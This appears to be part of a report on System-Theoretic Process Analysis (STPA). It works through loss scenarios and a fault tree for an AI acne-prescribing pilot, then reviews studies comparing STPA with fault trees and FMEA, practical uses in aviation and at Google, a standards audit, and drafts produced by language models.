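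Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete, meaning that a command can't be unsafe in any other way. But the proof doesn't cover the situations in which a command is unsafe. An analyst who didn't know that retinoids can be harmful in pregnancy could fill in every cell of the table and still miss that danger, so STPA teams need people who know the subject, in this case dermatologists.

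The analyst then converts each entry into a constraint on the controller, for example "the AI must not prescribe a retinoid to a pregnant patient", so that programmers can build it into the software and testers can check it.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why an unsafe control action might occur, and why a correct command might have no effect. The analyst starts from the entries in the table and adds detail to the control structure, such as which sensor or form supplies each piece of information. The results are loss scenarios, which the team uses to write further constraints, design changes and test cases.

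In 2024 Thomas published a more systematic procedure for this step. The analyst first writes one short scenario for each part of the control loop, and only then looks for detailed causes. For the patient who becomes pregnant while using a retinoid, the four short scenarios are:

1. **Controller:** The AI receives an answer showing that the patient is pregnant, but continues the treatment.
2. **Feedback:** The patient is pregnant, but the AI receives nothing that shows it.
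3. **Command path:** The AI ends the treatment, but the pharmacy dispenses another tube because the cancellation does not arrive.
4. **Controlled process:** The patient receives the instruction to stop, but goes on using the cream she has left.

This order helps because the analyst covers the whole loop before getting absorbed in one part. Someone who started with detailed causes might spend an afternoon on the AI's reasoning and never think about the leftover cream.

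In the feedback scenario, a loss occurs even though no component fails. When the patient signs up, she truthfully answers that she is not pregnant, and the AI prescribes a retinoid. Two months later she becomes pregnant. The weekly check-in asks for new photographs and whether her skin is sore, but not about pregnancy. Her skin is improving, so the app does not refer her to a physician. She assumes the app would have asked about pregnancy if it mattered. The AI continues the treatment because its information about whether she is pregnant is two months old.

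Testing the AI would not reveal an error in this scenario, and the original prescription was correct. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example in which an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage because the wheel sensors briefly read zero during a skid and the brake computer registers the aircraft as stopped.

A safety constraint for the pilot would be that the system must detect any change in a patient's health that makes a treatment unsuitable, and stop the treatment, within a set number of days. Doctors would choose the number. The constraint is worded to allow more than one solution. The company could add a question to the check-in, require patients to confirm their medical history before each renewal, or take retinoids off the AI's list.

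The other scenario starts with a software fault and ends with the physician not putting unsuitable treatments on hold. During the sampling stage, the company releases an app update with a bug that stops some patients' allergy answers from being saved. The AI treats the empty field as "no allergies" and prescribes creams these patients are allergic to. None of their prescriptions happens to be in that week's sample. Some patients report sore skin at the check-in, but acne creams often irritate the skin at first, so the app tells them to keep using the cream. The physician, who could stop the treatments, therefore has no reason to think they are unsuitable.

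Two weaknesses combine here, so the scenario leads to a constraint on each. *The AI must not prescribe a treatment while any answer it needs is missing.* And because other faults will get past that rule: *physicians must learn within a week of any fault that affects 2% or more of prescriptions.*

The usual mistake in this step is to stop too soon. "The AI believes that the patient is not pregnant" is an incomplete scenario, because the analyst also has to explain where the belief came from to know what to change.

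### When feedback is too thin

The constraint on physicians sets a standard that a weekly sample may not meet, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. If a fault affects a share f of prescriptions, one prescription picked at random is free of it with probability 1 − f. The probability that a random sample of k prescriptions contains at least one affected prescription is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

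Suppose that the fault affects 2% of prescriptions and that the physician checks 20 a week. Both figures are assumptions, since news reports do not give the size of the sample. The probability is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

In two weeks out of three, the physician would see nothing wrong. The sample would take three weeks on average to include an affected prescription. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 60 patients would by then have received a cream they were allergic to. The physician would need to check 149 prescriptions a week to have a 95% chance of including an affected one in that week's sample.

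Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the physician recognises the problem on seeing it. When an allergy is missing from the record, the physician sees an empty field, as they would for a patient with no allergies. If the physician recognised half of the affected prescriptions, the weekly probability of finding the fault would fall to about 18%.

It also matters whether the sample grows with the number of patients. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If a fault affected 2% of 1,000 weekly prescriptions, a 10% sample would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one affected prescription. A fixed sample of 20 would have about a one-in-three chance, however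 many patients joined.

The earlier stages of the acne pilot provide much more feedback. If the fault were present from the start, and each patient received one prescription, there would be a 13% chance that it affected none of the first 100 patients. It would almost certainly affect at least one of the first 500. A fault that affects 1 patient in 500 would have a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could reveal rarer problems in the AI's judgement.

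But the allergy fault arrives with an update after the 500th patient, so neither the early stages nor the advance tests could have caught it. The 500 reviewed patients are evidence only about the software as it was before the update. One remedy would be to return to full review for a while after every significant update, though this would take more of physicians' time. Another would be to check every prescription automatically for missing answers.

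### A fault tree for the same pilot

A fault tree for the sampling stage could have H-1 as its top event:

- **A patient uses an unsuitable treatment** (AND)
  - **The AI prescribes an unsuitable treatment** (OR)
    - The AI misjudges the photographs
    - The patient's record lacks an allergy
    - The patient gives a wrong answer
  - **No physician stops it** (OR)
    - The prescription is not in the weekly sample
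    - The physician checks the prescription but overlooks the problem

This tree has six minimal cut sets, each of which pairs one reason for the bad prescription with one reason why nobody stopped it. It also allows a calculation. Suppose that the AI prescribes an unsuitable treatment to 2% of patients, and that a physician who checks such a prescription overlooks the problem 1 time in 10. In the approval stage, the share of patients who use an unsuitable treatment is

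0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

In the sampling stage, with 20 checks among 1,000 prescriptions, 98% of the unsuitable prescriptions escape the sample, and the physician overlooks a tenth of the remaining 2%. The share becomes

0.02 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1) ≈ 0.02, or about 1 in 50.

The risk to each patient is nearly ten times as high. The tree also shows that a weekly sample barely protects individual patients, which the STPA left vague. The sample mainly helps reveal a fault so that the company can protect later patients. STPA identified the missing feedback but gave no figure for the risk.

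The multiplication is valid only if the physician's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Here they are not, because both read the same record, which is missing the allergy. A careful analyst would add the missing allergy to the tree as a common cause, and the figure for the approval stage would get worse.

The fault tree leaves out the pregnant patient because its first branch covers the moment of prescription, when the treatment was suitable. An analyst could add a branch called "a suitable treatment becomes unsuitable" to cover this scenario. In the STPA, the row about duration prompted the analyst to ask whether that could happen. The tree also leaves out patients who need a doctor and do not get one, because they belong under a different top event and would need a second tree. Drawing the control structure revealed the confusion over when the approval stage ends, and fault tree analysis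 has no equivalent step.

A worked example like this cannot show which method is better, because its writer knows the scenarios before drawing the tree. It does suggest that the two methods are useful for different questions, and that a team with enough time could use a tree to quantify the scenarios found with STPA.

### How the work grows

In the example, two commands produced eight unsafe control actions. The whole control structure has 11 commands, which makes 44 cells, four for each command. A cell can contain several unsafe control actions or none, and each unsafe control action can have several causes. If every command were equally complicated, the work would grow in proportion to the number of commands. It grows faster when controllers can interfere with each other, because the analyst also has to consider what happens if, for example, the physician puts a treatment on hold just as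 the AI renews it.

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger system, air taxi flights by small electric aircraft between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. The UK Department for Transport paid for the work. The controllers included the aviation regulator, air traffic control, the landing sites, the operator and the pilot. The team drew five control structures, ranging from licensing to landing, and found 317 unsafe control actions. The analysis was broad but not detailed, because the team treated the aircraft itself as a black box.

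The team took only the 110 most important unsafe control actions into the fourth step. From these it derived 377 causes and 432 requirements, or three to four of each per unsafe control action. At the same rate, all 317 unsafe control actions would have led to about 1,100 causes and 1,250 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, the team had 124 high-priority requirements. Experts judged that existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of them, and 27 of those gaps also affected helicopters that were already flying.

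Some of these findings are specific enough to act on. Air traffic controllers could clear an air taxi to continue without knowing that another aircraft had left its planned route, so the team proposed an automatic alert. Others would apply to almost any organisation, such as training staff adequately or reviewing a team's performance periodically. The total of 56 gaps therefore overstates how productive the analysis was, although even a generic requirement can matter if nobody is meeting it.

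Elizebeth and colleagues chose the 110 by combining the severity of the possible loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy and experts' scores for factors such as likelihood and how easy the problem would be to detect. Experts often scored the same unsafe control action very differently, so the team used a simulation to account for the spread. In some cases, one person reviewed the results for a whole organisation.

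Ranking at this point saves a lot of work, but the experts have to estimate how likely an unsafe control action is before anyone has looked for its causes. In the acne pilot, a doctor might give a low score to "the AI keeps a patient on a retinoid after she becomes pregnant", assuming that any weekly check-in would ask about pregnancy. The team would then set the entry aside without looking for its causes, and so would not discover that the question was missing.

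## Experiments and side-by-side comparisons

The most direct test of STPA is to apply it and another method to the same system and compare the results. Researchers have done this for train doors, car brakes, aircraft, a cargo spacecraft, nuclear plant controls and a fertiliser plant, and most concluded that STPA did better. The studies vary a lot in quality. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of STPA with an older method on a frontier AI system.

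### A controlled experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart tried fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Sixteen were master's students in fields such as embedded systems, and five were final-year undergraduates. The students had some experience with embedded software but little with safety analysis. The paper's acknowledgements name no outside funder.

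The students worked in three randomly assigned groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system. The systems were a controller for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each method was applied to all three systems, so no method had only the strongest group or the easiest system. Groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours to use it. At the end of each session, the group members merged their findings into one list of software safety requirements, for example that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

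| Average per session | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups' lead in effectiveness over both other methods was statistically significant, and so was FMEA's lead over fault trees.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the top row "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that someone found. They had no list of the real requirements, so they divided each method's count by the total from all three methods. The three averages add to exactly 100%, which can only happen if no two groups reported the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Three groups studying the same train door would surely report some of the same requirements, so the researchers probably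 counted duplicates separately. The top row therefore shows which method produced the longest lists, but not whether the STPA groups found anything that the others had missed.

The types of requirement come closer to answering that question, and here STPA's lead over FMEA is small. The classification probably helped the STPA groups, because the researchers took part of it from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which includes problems, such as missing feedback, that STPA tells analysts to look for.

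STPA took the most time, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that it is less efficient. But the STPA groups also wrote more requirements. Dividing the time by the share of requirements suggests they spent about 9% less time per requirement than the FMEA groups and 31% less than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, so some may have run out of time.

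The comparison rests on only nine lists, three for each method, because each group wrote a joint report. The shares also depend on each other, since a longer STPA list lowers the figures for the other two methods, and the statistical test does not account for this. The students did not know what the researchers expected to find, which reduces the risk of bias. But Abdulkhaleq also wrote a dissertation on building STPA into software development, and so was not a neutral judge.

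### FMEA and STPA on a car that brakes by itself

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference between the methods. They wanted further evidence, pointing out that people who helped develop STPA had carried out earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Swedish and Austrian public agencies funded the work.

The comparison used a system that detects obstacles in front of a car, warns the driver, and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One author had already done an STPA of it for an earlier study. A second author, with 20 years of industry experience, did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had spent about the same time.

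The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 of these were shared, with nine found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Their detailed list gives a slightly different result, because two of the STPA hazards each match two entries in the FMEA. The 13 shared FMEA entries therefore correspond to 11 STPA hazards, which leaves 11 that only STPA found. The percentages in the paper fit this count, and converting them back into numbers gives the following breakdown:

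| Type of hazard | Only STPA | Only FMEA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All hazards** | **11** | **8** | **11** |

The columns add up to more than the totals because some hazards belong to several types.

STPA found only two more hazards than the FMEA in interactions between components, the category closest to emergent risk. The FMEA found many software hazards, contrary to the claim that older methods cannot find them. Each method also missed six component failures that the other caught, so the STPA analysis could not have replaced the FMEA even for this type of hazard.

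The individual hazards are more informative than the totals. Only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, although supporters of STPA would expect their method to be good at finding problems when a computer hands control to a person. The FMEA analyst gave this failure a risk score of 80 out of 125, the highest in the table. The FMEA was also the only analysis to include an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors.

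The 11 hazards that only STPA found include unnecessary braking three times, once for each signal that could cause it. Counting it once would reduce the total to nine without changing what the analyst had discovered. Another of the 11 is a missing collision warning, which the analyst rated negligible because the automatic brakes should still work. Seven of the others had the highest severity rating, "catastrophic".

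STPA had a clearer advantage in identifying the causes of hazards. For the hazards that both methods found, the STPA analyst recorded more detailed causes, especially delayed or missing signals. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to STPA's prompts about missing, unsafe and late commands. They did not count the causes, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The overlap between the lists also allows a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. The FMEA included 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If it found half of all the hazards in the system, then its own total, which is 19 when counted in the same way as the STPA hazards, should be about half of the true number:

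22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38.

The analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about eight would remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch on one visit and checking how many of those caught on a second visit are marked. The calculation assumes that the two analyses are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both analysts probably found the obvious ones, so they may have missed more than eight.

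By the same reasoning, the STPA analyst found 11 of the 19 FMEA hazards, or 58%, while the FMEA analyst found 50% of the STPA hazards. This difference comes from only three hazards and could easily reflect the analysts rather than the methods, since only one person used each method.

### Adding STPA to an analysis that already exists

Several other studies compare a new STPA with an analysis that engineers had already completed for a real project. Sulaman and colleagues summarise two of them. In one, Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) studied the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. Its developers had used fault trees to identify hazards before certification. Ishimatsu and colleagues reported that STPA found every hazard cause in the existing analysis, as well as others involving software, system design and how the parts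 fitted together.

Fleming and colleagues (2012, 2013) studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, where they are out of radar range. They found 19 safety requirements missing from both official analysis documents. Leveson and Thomas co-authored this study and the spacecraft study.

Leveson and colleagues (2014) also compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing aircraft safety. ARP 4761 combines several techniques, including fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes. They used the worked example in ARP 4761, an aircraft wheel brake system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

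These studies deal with real aerospace engineering, and the spacecraft and air traffic analyses had a serious purpose. But analysts who come second can read the earlier work and concentrate on its gaps, and they also decide what counts as new. An official document may leave out a requirement because its authors never thought of it, or because another document already covers it. Jamal and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem at the fertiliser plant, because a fire had shown that the missing requirement mattered. The wheel brake example is also weaker evidence because it was written to teach a process, so its authors would have had less reason to search for every hazard than a team certifying a real aircraft.

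Leveson and colleagues also compared the methods on their underlying accident model and on how they treat software and people. STPA does well on these criteria almost by definition, since Leveson designed it around them. This comparison can explain why STPA might find more hazards, but checking whether it did requires comparing the lists of hazards each method produced.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of a system went wrong. It concludes that STPA is better for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems. The comparison covers how each method proceeds and the criteria for a good requirement, so it addresses the usefulness of the results as well as their number.

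### Nuclear plant controls

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electric utilities, published its own comparison in 2013. Utility engineers had told EPRI that traditional methods did not work as well as they wanted on digital controls. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, explained the findings to advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the transcript of *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

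Torok's main point was that analysts can concentrate on the parts that matter if they begin with the outcomes they want to avoid. An FMEA begins with the parts, so analysts spend a lot of time on failures that have no effect on safety. An engineer who knows every way a check valve can fail still can't say what a failure would do to the plant without knowing what the valve is for. Torok suggested, as a guess, that starting with outcomes might shorten a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages.

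STPA and fault tree analysis both start with outcomes, and Torok gave fault trees as an example of this approach. Much of the advantage that EPRI described is therefore an advantage over FMEA and does not help in choosing between STPA and fault tree analysis.

Torok also said that software with faults can be safe if the system around it contains the effects, while faultless software can cause trouble if its requirements are wrong. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, had never seen anyone deliver code without errors, even after months of testing, yet the systems had worked safely. These are reasons to analyse the whole system and not to judge a method by the number of software errors it finds, since some of them may not matter.

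EPRI concluded that no single method was adequate for the hazards of digital controls, according to Clark (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia responded by developing a process that draws on both STPA and fault trees. EPRI's conclusion is notable because its team at the meeting included John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook. His MIT dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, presents STPA as a way to find causes that fault trees overlook, such as flawed requirements.

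Singh's University of Tokyo thesis, *New Safety Analysis method as combination of STAMP & FTA*, also combines the two approaches. In its case studies, the combined method found every hazard the traditional method found, plus hazards caused by time delays. The calculated probability of the top event was also higher, which makes sense because a tree that omits causes will usually underestimate the risk.

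### Who compared STPA with what

There are eight comparisons, not counting Singh's combined method. Three included both fault trees and FMEA: the student experiment and the studies of the wheel brakes and the nuclear controls. The spacecraft study included fault trees, and the car study included FMEA. The other three used HAZOP, functional hazard analysis and the official air traffic analysis.

The student experiment is the only controlled one, so the experimental evidence that STPA finds more than fault trees consists of three STPA reports and three fault tree reports, all by students with two hours of training in each method. Drawing a fault tree well takes practice, as the common mistakes in NASA's pressure tank exercise show. The gap might have been smaller or larger with experienced analysts.

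STPA's developers took part in at least four of the eight comparisons. In the spacecraft study, they reported that STPA found everything the older analysis had found and more. Sulaman and colleagues, who had no part in developing STPA, found that it missed eight hazards that FMEA caught. One independent study is not enough to show that bias explains the difference. The developers may be better at using STPA. If so, their results show what experts can achieve with the method, and those of Sulaman and colleagues may be closer to what a typical company would get.

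The totals also don't show how serious the findings are. The student experiment gave every requirement equal weight. Sulaman and colleagues recorded severity for both methods, but the analysts used different scales and each rated only their own hazards.

### From brakes to AI agents

The student experiment and the car study are relevant to AI because they dealt with software that can cause harm without anything breaking, as an AI model can. The students are poor stand-ins for aerospace safety engineers, but their inexperience may make the results more applicable to AI companies, where many people also know software well and have never done a hazard analysis. The experiment suggests that such people can learn enough STPA in two hours to produce a longer list of requirements than they would with a fault tree or FMEA.

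There is also reason to expect FMEA to do worse on AI than it did on the car. The analyst could divide the collision avoidance system into sensors, controllers and brakes, each with its own function and ways to fail. A large language model may perform most of an AI product's functions, and engineers cannot divide it into parts with known functions. An FMEA might then have one row for the model, with "wrong output" as the failure. In STPA, the analyst asks which outputs would be dangerous and in what situation, which should give them more to analyze. The experiments did not test this prediction, which is based on how the methods work.

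STPA would also be harder to apply to a coding agent. The car's control structure had 14 signals, and the analyst could examine each one. A coding agent can run almost any command, so the analyst has to group its actions under headings such as "change access permissions" or "install software". Different analysts would choose different groups, and they could miss a hazard that falls between two of them. The train doors, brakes and aircraft warning equipment also behave the same way from day to day, whereas a developer may replace the model behind an agent every few months.

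The biggest gap concerns organisational and sociotechnical risk, which is a large part of the case for using STPA on AI. The students analysed only the software controllers of their three systems, not managers who set deadlines or reviewers who gradually stop checking. The car system involved little human input, and neither method found any human error hazards in it. The aerospace studies report findings about people and operations, but STPA's developers both conducted those studies and judged the results.

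A proper experiment would not have to take long. The training and analysis sessions in Stuttgart took 36 hours in total. Researchers could give several teams the same description of a coding agent and the company that runs it, including who approves changes and who reads the alerts. Some teams would use STPA, some fault trees and some FMEA, all for the same length of time. Judges who did not know which team had used which method would then merge duplicate findings and rate the severity of each.

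The judges would also need real incidents that the teams had not seen, to check how many each team had anticipated. These incidents would be harder to get than the volunteers, because the useful details, such as which warning a manager dismissed and why, are mostly in the developers' internal records.

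## Reports from practice: trials, pilots, audits and machine drafts

Aviation authorities, flight testers and Google have published accounts of using STPA on real systems. These accounts give some idea of whether the method found faults that mattered and how long the work took. Most are favourable, but few compare STPA with another method, and people who teach STPA helped produce several of them.

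### The aviation authorities' evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for. About 20 experts took part, from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's aviation agency and NASA. Before studying STPA, some of the experts listed the questions that an evaluation should answer. The group then took a short course and applied STPA to real aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. A separate team gathered records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the experts saw the records only after finishing their own analyses.

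One of the systems deals with an engine that sticks at high thrust. If this happens while the pilots are abandoning a takeoff, software shuts down the engine so the aircraft can stop. The same command would be dangerous in flight. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, a set of slides by the same two authors, lists three catastrophic design flaws the analysis found. One of them involves no failure. If the pilots move the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions, three systems interact and shut down both engines.

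Systems of this type had already twice shut down both engines of an aircraft. The first shutdown, in 2016, caused only delays. In the second, in 2018, the aircraft landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics found no broken part. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly match those found with STPA.

Checking the findings against events unknown to the analysts is a good test, and few studies of STPA include one. But an earlier STPA had already exposed flaws in a system of this kind, so the organisers could choose a system with flaws to find. Thomas and Van Houdt also don't report how many of the experts found each flaw, or how many of their other predictions have never come true. The comparison was with the original approval process, so nobody knows whether a second group with a fault tree and the same amount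 of time would have found the flaws too.

The earlier STPA is stronger evidence because it was done years before the two shutdowns, so hindsight could not have influenced it. In 2014, an analysis of a Rolls-Royce engine control system found a single failure that could have been catastrophic, as well as 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. The system had already passed the standard safety assessment and two years of flight tests, and the findings led to late design changes. Both shutdowns happened in equivalent systems that regulators had approved without STPA. After the second one, the changes to the software and procedures matched solutions from the 2014 analysis. However, this account comes from Thomas, who helped to develop STPA.

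At the end of the trial, the experts answered the questions from the beginning. All who responded said that STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. 87% said it should become part of safety assessments, and the others did not answer. A smaller share, 69%, said STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Another 6% said it would not have, and 25% did not answer. These three percentages fit a group of 16, so they probably represent 11, one and four people. The experts already knew what had caused the crashes, which makes it hard to judge what an analyst would have seen beforehand.

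Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the FAA's sponsors of the project, so both authors had a stake in the result. They acknowledge that the trial did not cover a full certification project and that the agencies have not adopted the experts' views as official positions. Some FAA staff in earlier STPA classes liked the method but doubted that it suited their job, including one who was "not sure how an oversight org would use directly".

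The experts also pointed out that manufacturers have little reason to show regulators what they find with STPA. New concerns could delay an aircraft's approval, while a competitor that used only the standard methods would face fewer questions. AI developers would have the same incentive to withhold findings if regulators began to review their hazard analyses.

An appendix to the evaluation summarises 60 uses of STPA in aviation, including further side-by-side comparisons. In a 2020 comparison, teams of professionals separately applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system without knowing about accidents the real design had caused. Only STPA identified the flaws responsible. This partly answers the complaint that the controlled evidence comes from students, although the summary doesn't give the number of teams or the time they spent. Many of the 60 reports come from annual STAMP workshops,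 and teams whose STPA found nothing would have had little reason to present there.

### A flight test programme

*An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (MacCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) gives a more mixed account of STPA, which it compares with the hazard analysis that flight testers normally use. The demonstrator was a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320, about one-eighth of full size, with several electric motors in place of the usual engines. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre developed it with European partners.

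They found that STPA identified risks and safeguards that the team might otherwise have missed. It also taught the testers more about the aircraft and forced them to work with the engineers who knew each system. But STPA took a lot of time to learn and apply, and the team had trouble using it to identify specific hardware or software failures. STPA also missed some component failures in Sulaman and colleagues' study of the self-braking car.

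### Google

Google is the best-documented user of STPA among software companies, and it also develops frontier AI models. Falzone and Thomas described its pilot in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this is a judgement made in hindsight.

Google engineers have since published more about how they use the method. In December 2024, USENIX, an association for computing professionals, published their account of a 2021 outage. Google runs a program that reduces a service's share of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut. It delayed the cut by several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the engineers received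 no warning, and the service went down.

The program did what its designers intended, but there was a problem with the feedback it received. Engineers had put a lot of effort into how the program calculated each cut, and much less into how it got data on what a service was using. Google says it has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems. Each analysis took some weeks of engineers' time, and the analyses together produced hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of consequences. Google does not say how many of these scenarios were serious, or how many an ordinary design review would have missed.

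*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes one finding in enough detail to assess. Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from outside organisations. A program compares each new list with the previous one and instructs Maps to add or remove closures where the lists differ. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the instruction to close it never takes effect in Maps. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and does not resend the instruction, and Maps continues to show drivers an open road.

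The program's process model was wrong because it assumed that Maps always matched the last list. It needed feedback about which closures Maps was showing. Klein and colleagues found the flaw from design documents in 26 engineer-hours. They estimate that fixing it after launch would have taken months, but give no breakdown. A good reviewer might also have found the flaw by asking what happens if an instruction gets lost. Still, 26 hours is a modest amount of work for a method that leads an ordinary team to ask that question.

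Organisational uses can take little work too. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes the analysis of a programme, apparently at Google, that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to about 50 hours of work.

Teaching people to use STPA on their own has been harder. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls that examples such as the Mars Polar Lander did not convince software engineers that the method applied to them. Google developed its own examples and a three-day workshop, which filled within days. Only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Google responded with shorter tutorials and a self-paced course. An AI company that wanted its engineers to adopt STPA could expect similar difficulties.

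Google's experience is not fully independent of STPA's developers. Thomas lists the company among the organisations he advises, and he, Klein and Holthaus taught the method together in March 2026 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). The accounts also mostly cover infrastructure and established products. They show that STPA can find design flaws in large software systems, but provide little evidence of how well it would work on the training or release of an AI model.

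### A standard, and a project that failed it

For years, any team could call its work an STPA. This became a problem as government bodies and large companies began to require the method in contracts. In March 2025 the standards organisation SAE International published J3307, the first standard to define a compliant STPA. It sets out the steps and tasks, their order and the documents a team must produce. A task force of practitioners from industries including aviation, cars, defence and software wrote it.

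A customer can use J3307 to check whether a supplier did the analysis, but not whether the supplier found the important hazards, because that also depends on how well the team knows the subject.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, used the standard to audit a government-funded project to apply STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the results were disappointing after several years of work. Thomas and Young reviewed the documents, interviewed the people involved and scored the project on 70 items, from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed").

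| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 (not addressed) | 57 |
| 1 (partially addressed) | 10 |
| 2 (mostly addressed) | 1 |
| 3 (fully addressed) | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for carrying out and reviewing the work. They acknowledge that J3307 did not exist until March 2025, so for much of the project the team could not have known what the standard would require.

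Their explanation is plausible. A team that skips most of the steps has not really tested STPA, just as a tree full of boxes labelled "Software Fails" does not test fault tree analysis. But Thomas and Young both have an interest in this conclusion. Thomas co-developed STPA, Young created a version of it for security and works as a consultant, and they recommend investing in training, facilitators and certified practitioners. They also say that without the standard, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work".

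If every failed project is said to have used the method incorrectly, no failure can count against the method. The audit does not show whether incorrect use caused this failure, because Thomas and Young scored a project that was already in trouble and did not score successful ones, some of which might also have done badly. Chopart (2026) reviewed 126 studies of STPA in aerospace and found that a significant share of published analyses were incomplete and had no independent validation. If incomplete analyses often produce useful results, incompleteness alone cannot explain why this project failed.

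The demand for expert help is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in Stuttgart, where students used STPA productively after two hours of training, possibly because train doors are much simpler than a government information system. A team can see all of a small control structure at once, but on a large system it has to decide what to leave out. Holthaus reports that even a two-day workshop was too short to teach Google's engineers how much detail to include.

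It may matter little to an organisation considering STPA whether the method is flawed or just difficult. If talented engineers can spend years on it without success, the cost of using STPA includes an experienced facilitator. Thomas and Van Houdt say that facilitators typically need years of experience leading large projects. Probably few people have both that experience and a good knowledge of AI development.

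J3307 could make claims about STPA easier to test. Auditors can now score an analysis before anyone knows how the system will perform, whereas supporters could previously wait until after a failure to decide what the team should have done. If projects with high scores regularly miss serious hazards, poor execution will no longer be an adequate explanation.

### Whether analysts agree

If two competent teams applied STPA to the same system and produced very different lists, a customer who hired only one of them would get a partial picture. No published study appears to have set out to measure how much such lists differ. The closest evidence is a second-hand account from Thomas and Van Houdt, who say that other groups later used the Rolls-Royce engine control system to test the consistency of people with standard STPA training. These people consistently found the system's flaws, including the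 catastrophic one, but the summary gives no figures.

Even good figures would show only that practitioners find the same known flaws. Their complete lists of flaws could still differ greatly. Practitioners might also disagree about priorities, since experts in the air taxi study often gave the same unsafe control action very different scores.

Agreement is hard to measure because analysts describe the same problem in different words. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which compares analyses by different language models. Their software at first matched only identical labels, so it showed total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controller. They then counted shared words. Matching by meaning produced match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than counting shared words did. A study of human analysts would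 need independent judges to decide which findings were the same, or its result would depend mostly on the matching rule.

### Drafts by language models

The number of unsafe control actions grows quickly with the size of the system, so researchers have asked language models to write them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that models can help because STPA divides the work into clearly defined tasks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises early trials in which about half of the output, or less, was correct.

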